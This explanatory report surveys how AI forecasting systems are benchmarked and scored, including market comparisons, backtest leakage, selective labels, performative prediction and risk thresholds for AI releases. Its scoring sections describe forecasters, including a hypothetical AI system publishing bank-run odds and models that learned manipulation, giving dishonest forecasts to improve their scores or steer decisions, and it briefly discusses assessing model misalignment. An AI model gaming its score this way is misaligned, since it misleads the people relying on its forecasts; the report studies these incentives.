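*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether entrants forecast more accurately than the market. By August 2026, 527 entrants had at least 50 resolved market questions each, and 442 of them were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 13 would appear significantly more accurate by chance even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market.

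Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, since others had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for ranking high on much the same questions.

The benchmark subtracts the error of the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown. This makes the test stricter than the comparison with the shown price that Dominus describes. The newer price has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so a forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would appear to do worse than the market. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

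Weaker systems forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench's organisers run their own basic models on the same questions with and without it. Converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, the typical results are about 0.24 without the price and 0.10 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score better than either, at about 0.085.

But a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

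If a market exists for a question, a system that copies its price adds nothing, because the user can look up the current price on the day of the decision. Most questions about a firm's own plans have no market, and a score that relied on market prices is weak evidence of how well the system would do on them.

### When a less accurate forecast is still useful

A system can be less accurate than the market and still contain information that the market price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model research a question separately, and a supervising model runs further searches on the points where they disagree. A final correction moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

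Alur and colleagues tested an AI forecasting system on 322 active prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. The system was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.1258 against 0.1106 (lower is better). But combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone.

The mathematics of averaging shows when this can happen. Let w be the weight given to the system and D the mean squared difference between its forecasts and the market's. Then

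combined Brier score = (1 − w) × market's score + w × system's score − w(1 − w) × D

Giving the system a small weight in an average with the market improves on the market's score if D, the mean squared difference between their forecasts, is larger than the gap between their scores, here 0.0152. For the system to help, its forecasts therefore had to differ from the market's by a root-mean-square of more than about 12 percentage points. A system that copied the price exactly would have a D of zero and add nothing. One that copied the price with random errors would also add nothing, because its D would equal the gap on average.

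The AIA system also did well without seeing a price. On ForecastBench's market questions, it scored 0.085 using only its own searches, compared with 0.096 for the market price. With both its searches and the market price, it scored 0.075. The score without a price is more relevant to questions that have no market, though the test covered only 76 questions, all about past events.

Alur and colleagues spaced the dates in the 322-market test evenly between each market's opening and its actual resolution. These dates don't correspond to a user's decisions, because a user can't know in advance when a market will resolve if it might resolve early. Because of this spacing, the results also don't give the system's accuracy a fixed number of days after a question opens.

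### How later information gets into backtests

Backtesting means testing a forecaster on past events. It gives immediate results and lets researchers choose any date, but the test is valid only if the forecaster has no information from after that date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish between inputs that include later information and training data that includes the outcome.

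Search engines often cause the first problem. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A search for "Google stock price analysis" can return a page that reveals the answer, even with a filter for articles from before July 2024, because publishers update old pages.

Alur and colleagues checked 502 search records by hand and estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. At that rate, if each question involved ten independent searches, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak. The team concluded that leaks didn't explain their system's accuracy, and a small live test on open markets supported this.

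Economic data can leak less obviously. The US government publishes each month's inflation figure about ten days after the month ends, but databases file it under the month it describes. If a backtest of a decision made on 31 March includes the March figure, it uses information that wasn't available until April.

Guan and Chen (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, avoided this by using the estimate of current inflation that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland had published by the decision date. At the end of each of the 36 months from April 2023 to March 2026, a small language model ranked seven investment styles, such as buying small companies or cheap ones, by expected return. Month-ends are plausible decision points because investors could adjust their holdings then.

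The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.131, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. The 95% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.28, so the true value could be zero. A simple method without a language model averaged the outcomes that followed the four most similar past months. It had a lower average correlation (0.070) but a slightly higher median (0.161 against 0.154).

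Clean inputs didn't rule out the second kind of leak, because the model came out in 2024 and its training data could have included some of the 2023 results. But its average correlation was no higher in the first year (0.111) than in the next two (0.165 and 0.117), so there is no sign that such a leak helped.

### Do forecasts change enough when news arrives?

Someone who asks an AI system for a new forecast after a news report needs to know whether it will revise its forecast sensibly. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. They chose moments when someone had commented on the question, then found the most closely related article from the week before. Each model made one forecast as of the question's opening date and another with the news item.

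Yuan and colleagues compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast, which could go up, go down or stay the same. The best model matched the crowd's direction 35% of the time, hardly better than guessing among three options. When they asked the models only which way the forecast should move, the best result was 49%. The two larger models did worse when given all the news since the question opened instead of one item. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models respond too weakly to new evidence.

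The result is weak evidence about current systems. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by 2026 standards. They also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could only change a forecast in steps of about ten percentage points, even though the test counted a crowd move from 60% to 63% as a rise. The test also scored the models on whether they agreed with the crowd, regardless of whether the crowd turned out to be right.

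*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by replaying 230 Polymarket events that opened and closed between March and May 2026, using an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles. Twelve models forecast each event at the same dates, with at least three dates per event and 797 in total, and were scored against the actual outcomes. The table shows their average Brier scores, halved to match the 0 to 1 scale. Most events had more than two possible outcomes, and giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.386.

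| Part of the event's life | Models without research tools | Models with research tools | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.38 | 0.335 | 0.299 |
| Last third | 0.38 | 0.303 | 0.219 |

As news arrived, models that could search the archive improved their scores from one date to the next, by an average of 0.036 when there was a lot of new evidence and 0.004 when there was little. In this run they started afresh on each date, so the improvement came from new research rather than from revising an earlier answer. Letting them carry notes from one date to the next made research more efficient but improved accuracy for only six of the twelve models.

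The market improved faster than the average model with research tools, and its lead grew from 0.037 in the first third of an event to 0.084 in the last. The loss of accuracy from relying on a model instead of the market was therefore smaller early in an event, when many decisions have to be made. Over all dates, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.273 with notes, compared with 0.249 for the market.

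Ye and colleagues favoured dates with heavy news coverage and large price movements, which may be harder or easier to forecast than ordinary days. They also left out events where the market was already nearly certain of the right answer. That removed some of the market's easiest successes, so its true lead may be larger. As in the AIA test, nobody could have known at the time which dates belonged to the last third.

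### Scoring the decision and the cost of advice

*Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) scores how language models use forecasts. The model sets capacity for each three-hour block of a day, either one or seven days ahead. Of the 1,251 cases, 1,091 are about electricity demand in the US and 160 are about cycle hire in London. Real demand data determine the result, though the contracts are simulated.

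Each unit of unused capacity carries a penalty of 0.3, and each unit of unmet demand carries a penalty between 1 and 2, depending on the time. If there were no limits on how quickly capacity could change and the shortage penalty were 1, a model should add a unit when the chance of needing it is above 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or 23%. The threshold falls to 13% if the shortage penalty is 2.

The model can use free methods based on past demand or buy forecasts from specialised statistical models. Its final score gives equal weight to avoidable decision loss and the share of the forecast budget it spends.

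| Policy | Decision loss | Budget spent | Final score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.3044 | 2.5% | 0.396 |
| Free forecast from past demand at that hour | 0.3165 | 0% | 0.515 |
| Always buying one advanced forecast (Chronos-2) | 0.3050 | 96% | 0.865 |
| Perfect knowledge of demand | 0.2676 | – | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra bought a few cheap short-range forecasts and made decisions about as good as those based on the expensive ones. It removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss left by the free method. In a separate comparison on 16 cases, including forecast costs in the goal stated in its instructions cut its spending by 98.5% and raised its decision loss by only 1.6%. The smaller models all scored worse than the free method, often because they failed to submit a valid plan.

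The results come from only 16 dates, and one spell of weather can affect many places, so the cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The score also leaves out the cost of running GPT-6 Astra. But unlike most forecasting benchmarks, the test takes its decision dates from a fixed schedule, and it can score every decision completely because demand doesn't depend on the capacity chosen.

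### Accuracy on a user's own date

| Test | Who set the date | Time before resolution | Treatment of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Organiser, one due date per round | A week to ten years | Not scored |
| FutureEval | Organiser, when each question closed to forecasts | Up to about five months | Not scored |
| Alur and colleagues | Researchers, five evenly spaced dates | Depended on the market's lifetime | Each date scored |
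| Guan and Chen | Calendar, every month-end | About a month | New ranking each month |
| Yuan and colleagues | Timing of users' comments | Varied | Compared with the crowd's updates |
| Ye and colleagues | Researchers, favouring days with news | Two days to three months | Each date scored |
| Nagashima | Fixed schedule | One or seven days | Not scored |

These tests support using a good AI system on a date the user chooses, at least for questions that resolve within a few months. A firm that requests a forecast on day 20 gets a fresh one, which is the kind FutureEval scores. The evidence is weaker for distant events. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but its human baseline is from July 2024, so comparisons with superforecasters can't yet cover more than about two and a half years.

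None of the headline results measures how often an attack follows a forecast of 0.20 made with 80 days left. Average scores can also hide poor performance near the firm's threshold. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions had a price near 0 or 100%, and a system can do well on those without being much help to a firm whose close decisions are around 0.30.

The firm could test this itself by replaying past questions on the twentieth day after each one opened, since Ye and colleagues' software lets researchers change the forecast dates. The questions would need to be similar to the firm's own and date from after the model's training data ended. The firm could then record what it would have done at its own threshold and what that would have cost. In Ye and colleagues' study, a forecast from GPT-5.5 without notes cost $5.85, so 200 questions would cost about $1,200.

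## What can be scored when the forecast changes the outcome?

Even if the firm delays its launch, it learns whether the library is attacked, but many other harms can happen only if a launch goes ahead. If a forecast stops such a launch, the outcome needed to judge the forecast is missing.

Suppose a reviewer estimates the chance that each of 100 proposed products will cause a serious accident. Cancelling a launch costs 3 and an accident costs 10, so the action threshold is 0.30. The reviewer gives 80 products a risk of 0.05 and the other 20 a risk of 0.60. The firm launches the 80 and cancels the 20, and four of the launched products cause serious accidents.

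Four accidents in 80 launches is 5%, as forecast, and the average Brier score on those launches is 0.0475. But the firm can't count the false alarms among the 20. The table gives four possibilities that all fit what the firm observed.

| Accidents the 20 cancelled launches would have caused | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 20 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Brier score over all 100 products | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.070 |
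| Share of dangerous products caught | 0% | 60% | 75% | 83% |
| AUROC over all 100 products | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Amount saved by cancelling | −60 | 0 | 60 | 140 |

The reviewer may have cost the firm 60 or saved it 140. If six of the 20 products would have caused accidents, cancelling all 20 broke even. The firm can't tell whether the true number was higher or lower, because the cancelled products have no outcomes.

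The forecasts also determined which products the firm could use to test them. On the 80 launches alone, the reviewer's AUROC is 0.50, because all 80 got the same forecast. This selection also distorts comparisons with other forecasters. If a rival would have cancelled 20 of the products that the firm launched, the firm can count the rival's false alarms among those 20, but it can't count the reviewer's because the products the reviewer flagged were never launched.

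A reviewer who is scored only on completed launches has a reason to exaggerate risk. Suppose the reviewer believes a product's risk is 0.20. An honest forecast leads to a launch and an expected Brier score of 0.16, much worse than the reviewer's average. A forecast of 0.31 leads to a cancellation and no score, but the firm then pays 3 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is a case's recorded outcome, and the labels are selective because earlier decisions determined which cases have one. Bail is the standard example. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that researchers can see whether a defendant committed a crime before trial only if a judge released that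 defendant. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether that person would have committed a crime.

Medical researchers have studied a related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they never discover some of the cases they missed. Unrecorded outcomes can therefore hide misses as well as false alarms, depending on which cases people follow up.

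One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses such estimates, but notes that the data can't determine a model's average loss without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that launched and cancelled products with the same recorded features are equally risky. It fails if the reviewer cancelled a product because of something not in the records, such as a worrying conversation with an engineer.

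Even complete records may not be enough to correct for a biased sample. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here. Many of them give extra weight to launched products of a kind that the firm usually cancels, but if the firm always cancels that kind, there are no launched products to weight. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest filling some of the gaps using cases on which experts consistently agree, though the filled-in data will repeat any mistake that all the reviewers share.

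*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient decision-makers are. Suppose a firm assigns products to reviewers at random. A lenient reviewer launches 95 of 100 products. A strict one launches 80 of another 100, and six of those 80 cause accidents. To test a model against the strict reviewer, the firm takes the lenient reviewer's 95 launches and removes the 15 that the model rates riskiest. If three of the remaining 80 caused accidents, the model did better than the strict reviewer with the same number of launches. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, so it gives no information about the five products the lenient reviewer cancelled, which may be the most dangerous.

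Inconsistent decisions can help in the same way. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models the screening of job applicants and treats noise in people's choices as an accidental experiment, because it gives some applicants a chance that a consistent recruiter would have denied them. In the model, an algorithm trained on these choices can remove human biases only if the choices were noisy enough. A firm with one careful, consistent reviewer may therefore learn less about its false alarms than a firm with several erratic reviewers.

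Researchers can also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. It scores models in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and against experts' guesses on the rest. Keeping the two groups separate is sensible, because a good score on the second shows only that the model agrees with the experts.

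### Forecasts that cause or prevent the event

In performative prediction, the forecast changes the outcome. This differs from the bail example, where the outcome is missing but the forecast need not affect what a released defendant does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that changing the outcome is sometimes the whole purpose of a forecast, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it. If a forecast that gives an accident a probability of 0.60 prompts a repair that prevents it, the forecast's Brier score is 0.36. If everyone had ignored the forecast and the accident had happened, the score would have been better, at 0.16.

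Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because it triggers the care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because it doesn't.

| Published forecast | Extra care? | Actual chance of death | Expected Brier score |
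|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 0.71 | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The most accurate forecast is exactly 0.70, the highest forecast at which the patient gets no extra care. A forecaster who cared only about the Brier score would choose it, and 90% of these patients would die.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the intensive care example, a forecaster could put the risk of death just over 70% for two in seven patients and just under 70% for the rest. Overall, 70% of the patients would die, in line with the forecasts, but giving everyone the extra care would reduce that to 20%.

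Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

They call a forecast honest if it equals the chance of the event once the forecast is public. Here the honest forecasts are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. But the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 1.00. Publishing it creates a 94.6% chance of a run, so its expected score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 0.10 (lower is better). The system therefore gets a better score with a forecast that almost certainly destroys the bank than with an honest one that the bank would probably survive.

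A short calculation shows how large the distortion can be. The expected Brier score is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p². Setting its slope to zero shows that any best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5)

where f′(p) is how much the risk changes when the forecast changes slightly. If a one-point rise in the forecast raises the risk by 0.2 points, a forecaster whose best report is 0.90 is overstating a risk of 0.82. The distortion disappears if the forecast has no influence.

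Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the report with the best expected score is dishonest in some situations, even if there is only one honest forecast. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best report as close as they like to an honest one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this. In their simulations with the ordinary quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

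### Steering the decision

The hospital could avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one for if the patient gets extra care and one for if they don't. Once the hospital has chosen, neither forecast further affects the patient. But the hospital uses the forecasts to choose and then sees the outcome of only the option it chose, so the forecaster may try to steer it towards an option that is easy to predict.

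Hudson retells an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. Suppose a firm can launch a web version or a phone version of a product, and will choose whichever is more likely to succeed. The forecaster believes the web version has a 0.50 chance of success and the phone version a 0.25 chance.

| | Honest forecaster | Dishonest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the web version | 0.50 | 0.20 |
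| Forecast for the phone version | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The firm launches | Web version | Phone version |
| Actual chance of success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster's expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

Lying improves the forecaster's score by a quarter and halves the firm's chance of success. Nobody discovers the lie, because the firm never launches the web version and the forecast for the phone version was honest. The same lie also improves the forecaster's logarithmic score (0.562 against 0.693, where lower is better). Othman and Sandholm proved that when one forecaster advises a firm that always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem.

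The same incentive affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision market has one prediction market for each possible action, and cancels all trades in the markets for actions that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3.

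If the trader corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind, the solar trades are cancelled and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pretends that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects a reward for correcting the solar price and loses nothing on the false claim about wind, because the wind trades are cancelled. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, this kind of manipulation is possible only if some markets end up void and prices affect which ones.

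### Random decisions

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore honesty by sometimes choosing at random. Every action must have some chance of happening, and the forecaster's score must be divided by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the firm launches the better-looking version with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The forecaster's expected score is

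0.9 × (score on the favoured version / 0.9) + 0.1 × (score on the other version / 0.1)

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two expected scores, so a forecaster can no longer improve their score by steering the choice. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. One who says 0.20 for the web version expects 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275, which is worse.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. Students will study every topic equally if every question has some chance of being marked and the assistant gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be chosen.

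A market with strict incentives for honesty can't avoid this randomness, because traders have no reason to be accurate about an action that can never happen. The probability of choosing an unattractive action can be tiny, but its score is then very noisy, because the score for an action with a 1% chance of being chosen is multiplied by 100. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) found in simulations that software agents with different information could learn from such scores as efficiently as one agent that had all of it. However, simulated agents can make many mistakes without real consequences.

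Random decisions can do a lot of harm. If the firm launched each of the reviewer's 20 cancelled products with a probability of 10%, it would launch about two, far too few to tell a 60% risk from a 30% risk. With 2,000 such products, it would launch about 200 and could estimate the accident rate to within about seven percentage points. But if the reviewer was right, about 120 of those launches would cause accidents. Hudson adds that people often can't credibly commit to taking a sufficiently bad action.

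### Rewarding good advice

A firm that can't randomise can pay an adviser for good decisions instead of accurate forecasts. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. The Brier score is a bad way to pay this expert because it favours predictable actions. If cancelling a launch has a certain result and launching has an uncertain one, the expert can get a perfect score by recommending cancellation.

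Their solution amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose the expert reports an expected profit of m, the actual profit is y, and the expert receives

m × y − m²/2

An expert who reports an expected profit of m earns what they would by buying m shares at a price that rises steadily from zero. Suppose launching has an expected profit of 6, while cancelling and spending the money elsewhere brings a certain profit of 4. An expert who recommends launching and reports 6 expects to earn 18. Exaggerating the profit to 8 reduces this to 16, and recommending cancellation reduces it to 8. The expert therefore has a reason not to raise false alarms, even though nobody can count them.

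The firm learns less with this method. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the firm can reward honesty about a recommended action's expected value, but that rewarding honesty about other details, such as the probability of a particular accident, would give the expert a reason to recommend the wrong action. The firm also has to put a value on every outcome, which is straightforward for profits but hard for deaths. If an outcome bankrupted the firm, the shares would be worthless however many people were harmed.

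Hudson's method keeps ordinary forecasts but scores at least two forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is their accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero, like Peer scores on Metaculus. Steering the firm towards a predictable action no longer helps a forecaster, because it makes forecasting easier for everyone. The firm can then always take the action it prefers. For example, one forecaster might give 0.20 for the web version while the other honestly gives 0.50. If the firm believes the more favourable forecast for each version, it still launches the web version, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is −0.09.

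The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities and don't collude. In small experiments, training models to compete in this way improved their accuracy and the resulting decisions, and removed manipulation they had already learned. But the basic method gives forecasters only a weak reason to be honest about actions the firm doesn't take, and it doesn't show what would have happened to the 20 cancelled products.

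*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies whether an observer can tell which of two sides is better informed: a decision-maker or a rival adviser, such as a government and its opposition. The observer sees both sides' choices but only the results of the decision-maker's. If both sides choose at the same time, a score exists that identifies the better-informed one in the long run. When the choice is whether to accept a risky project, such a score also exists if the adviser goes first, but not if the decision-maker does. A firm that wants to judge its critics should therefore ask for their recommendations before it announces its own decision.

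Using a score to test which side is better informed can make decisions worse. Babichenko assumes that both sides care only about passing the test, and proves that with two options, no such score can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the achievable benefit. Choosing by coin toss also achieves half. A decision-maker who also cares about results might do better.

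### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast estimates what difference the second event would make to the first. The two can differ widely. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might help them win and then continue, so the answer could be yes even if their policies do no harm.

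The launch decision has the same difficulty. Suppose security agencies issue a warning about the shared library half the time. The chance of an attack is 50% after a warning and 10% otherwise, whatever the firm does. The firm delays 80% of its launches after a warning and 20% otherwise. Attacks then follow 42% of delays and 18% of on-time launches. Conditional forecasts of 0.42 and 0.18 would be perfectly calibrated, but a manager who read them as causal would think delays cause attacks.

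Asking separately about launches with and without a warning fixes the problem in this example, because the forecasts for a delay and a launch are then the same. Alexander reports that forecasters could approximate causal forecasts by adding more conditions like this. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a test of how well it works. The method depends on including every condition that affects both the decision and the outcome. Randomising the decision avoids that requirement, because warnings are then equally common before launches and delays.

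AI systems that answer ordinary forecasting questions well may not do as well on conditional ones. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. Experts there told Alexander in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. Several companies were already selling conditional forecasts, but a new benchmark was still a few months away.

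The institute is also using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can save a game, play on from that point many times, then reload it and change one decision. This shows them the full range of results for both choices, which is impossible with a real decision. Games are simpler than the world, so the most useful result may be the gap between a system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts, if a similar gap exists outside the game.

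Randomised experiments already provide some real-world evidence. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave language models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

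That is good evidence of causal forecasting skill, though a few papers account for much of the error. The questions concern average effects on groups of people in planned studies, so they are much closer to a hospital's choice of treatment policy than to a firm's decision about one unusual launch.

### When random decisions are unacceptable

A firm that won't launch a product with a 60% risk of an accident might still agree to decide by coin toss when the forecast is close to its threshold for cancelling. At a forecast of 0.35, launching has an expected loss of 3.5 and cancelling has a loss of 3, so each launch chosen by the toss adds only 0.5 to the expected loss. After 100 such launches, the firm could estimate the accident rate for products with that forecast, with a standard error of about five percentage points. This tests forecasts near the threshold, but not whether products rated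 at 0.60 are really that dangerous. A reviewer could also avoid the test by keeping forecasts out of the range where the firm randomises.

Releasing a product in stages lets a firm observe outcomes on a smaller scale before the full launch. Suppose a product would have a million users and the firm starts with 1% of them. If the product harms one user in 1,000, about ten of the first 10,000 will be harmed and the firm will probably notice. If it harms one in a million, the firm has only a 1% chance of seeing any harm at this stage. The firm also learns little from a small release about harms that take years to appear, or about attackers who wait until a product is popular. To use the first-stage results for scoring, the firm needs a forecast for that stage as well as for the full launch.

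Another option is to run a forecasting model silently, without showing its forecasts to the people who decide, as two of the sepsis studies did. This keeps the forecasts from affecting the outcome, though existing decisions still can. Suppose a model's forecasts would have led a firm to cancel 20 products, but the firm didn't see them and launched 16 of the 20. The firm can count the false alarms among those 16, but it can't check the forecasts for the four it didn't launch. Silent running is easiest to justify before anyone has good reason to trust the model. Once the model's warnings are credible, withholding them to get a better test puts people at risk.

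The firm can also use intermediate outcomes that it can observe without a full launch, such as audit failures or near misses. Suppose it audits the 20 cancelled products and 12 fail. Among launched products, 40% of those that failed an audit later caused an accident, compared with 2% of those that passed. If the same rates apply, the cancelled products would have caused about five accidents, just below the six at which cancelling breaks even. But the cancelled products may be riskier than launched products with the same audit result. If 60% of those that failed would have caused an accident, the estimate rises to about seven and the cancellations were worthwhile. The firm can check how well audits predict accidents only for products it launched, so some of the original uncertainty remains.

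## Can risk estimates for AI releases be scored at the release decision?

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards. The decision has a date, like the firm's launch on day 20, so a spot score is possible in principle. The score requires a probability that the company recorded before the release and an outcome to compare it with. Companies rarely publish such probabilities, and the disasters they most want to avoid happen too rarely to test the probabilities against.

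### Thresholds and safety arguments

The most direct rule for a release is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI company could similarly limit how much a release may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage.

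A risk threshold serves the same purpose as an action threshold, but it can't be calculated from two known costs. Someone has to weigh harms to the public against benefits, decide how much safeguards may cost, and allow for uncertainty about all of these. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a further difficulty with the largest harms: if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the expected harm would be the same whether the risk was 1% or one in a billion.

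A capability threshold is instead defined by something a model can do, which is easier to test. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still very unreliable. They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. The product reviewer scored only on completed launches had the opposite incentive, to produce high estimates.

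Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared how three developers define dangerous ability in cyberattacks.

| Developer | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | None since February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities |
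| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns harm and OpenAI's concern ability, so the same model could reach "High" without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Developers have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, question whether the method suits AI. Engineers designed it for mature systems with well-understood risks, and a safety case can't rule out a risk that nobody has thought of.

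Anthropic's policy has moved from fixed rules towards arguments of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic says it can't commit to following all of these recommendations alone. It weighs risks against benefits, and its chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. This may be sensible, but it makes the decision harder to score, because an outsider can't tell what risk estimate would have stopped a release.

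### How often do companies give a number?

Published release decisions rarely give a numerical probability of catastrophe, and none of the cyber thresholds above contains one. Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but all four overall ratings in the February *Risk Report* (2026) are verbal. They range from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new chemical and biological weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts both verbal and numerical estimates. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a company can describe a risk as "moderate" or give a range of percentages.

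Verbal estimates are hard to combine as well as hard to score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that severe, undetected misalignment that broadly affected a model's behaviour was "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) The report supports this with four claims, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these mean 15% and 30%. Someone who started from even odds and treated the claims as four independent pieces of evidence would put the probability of such misalignment at 0.6%. If the claims all rested on the same evidence, the probability could be as high as 15%.

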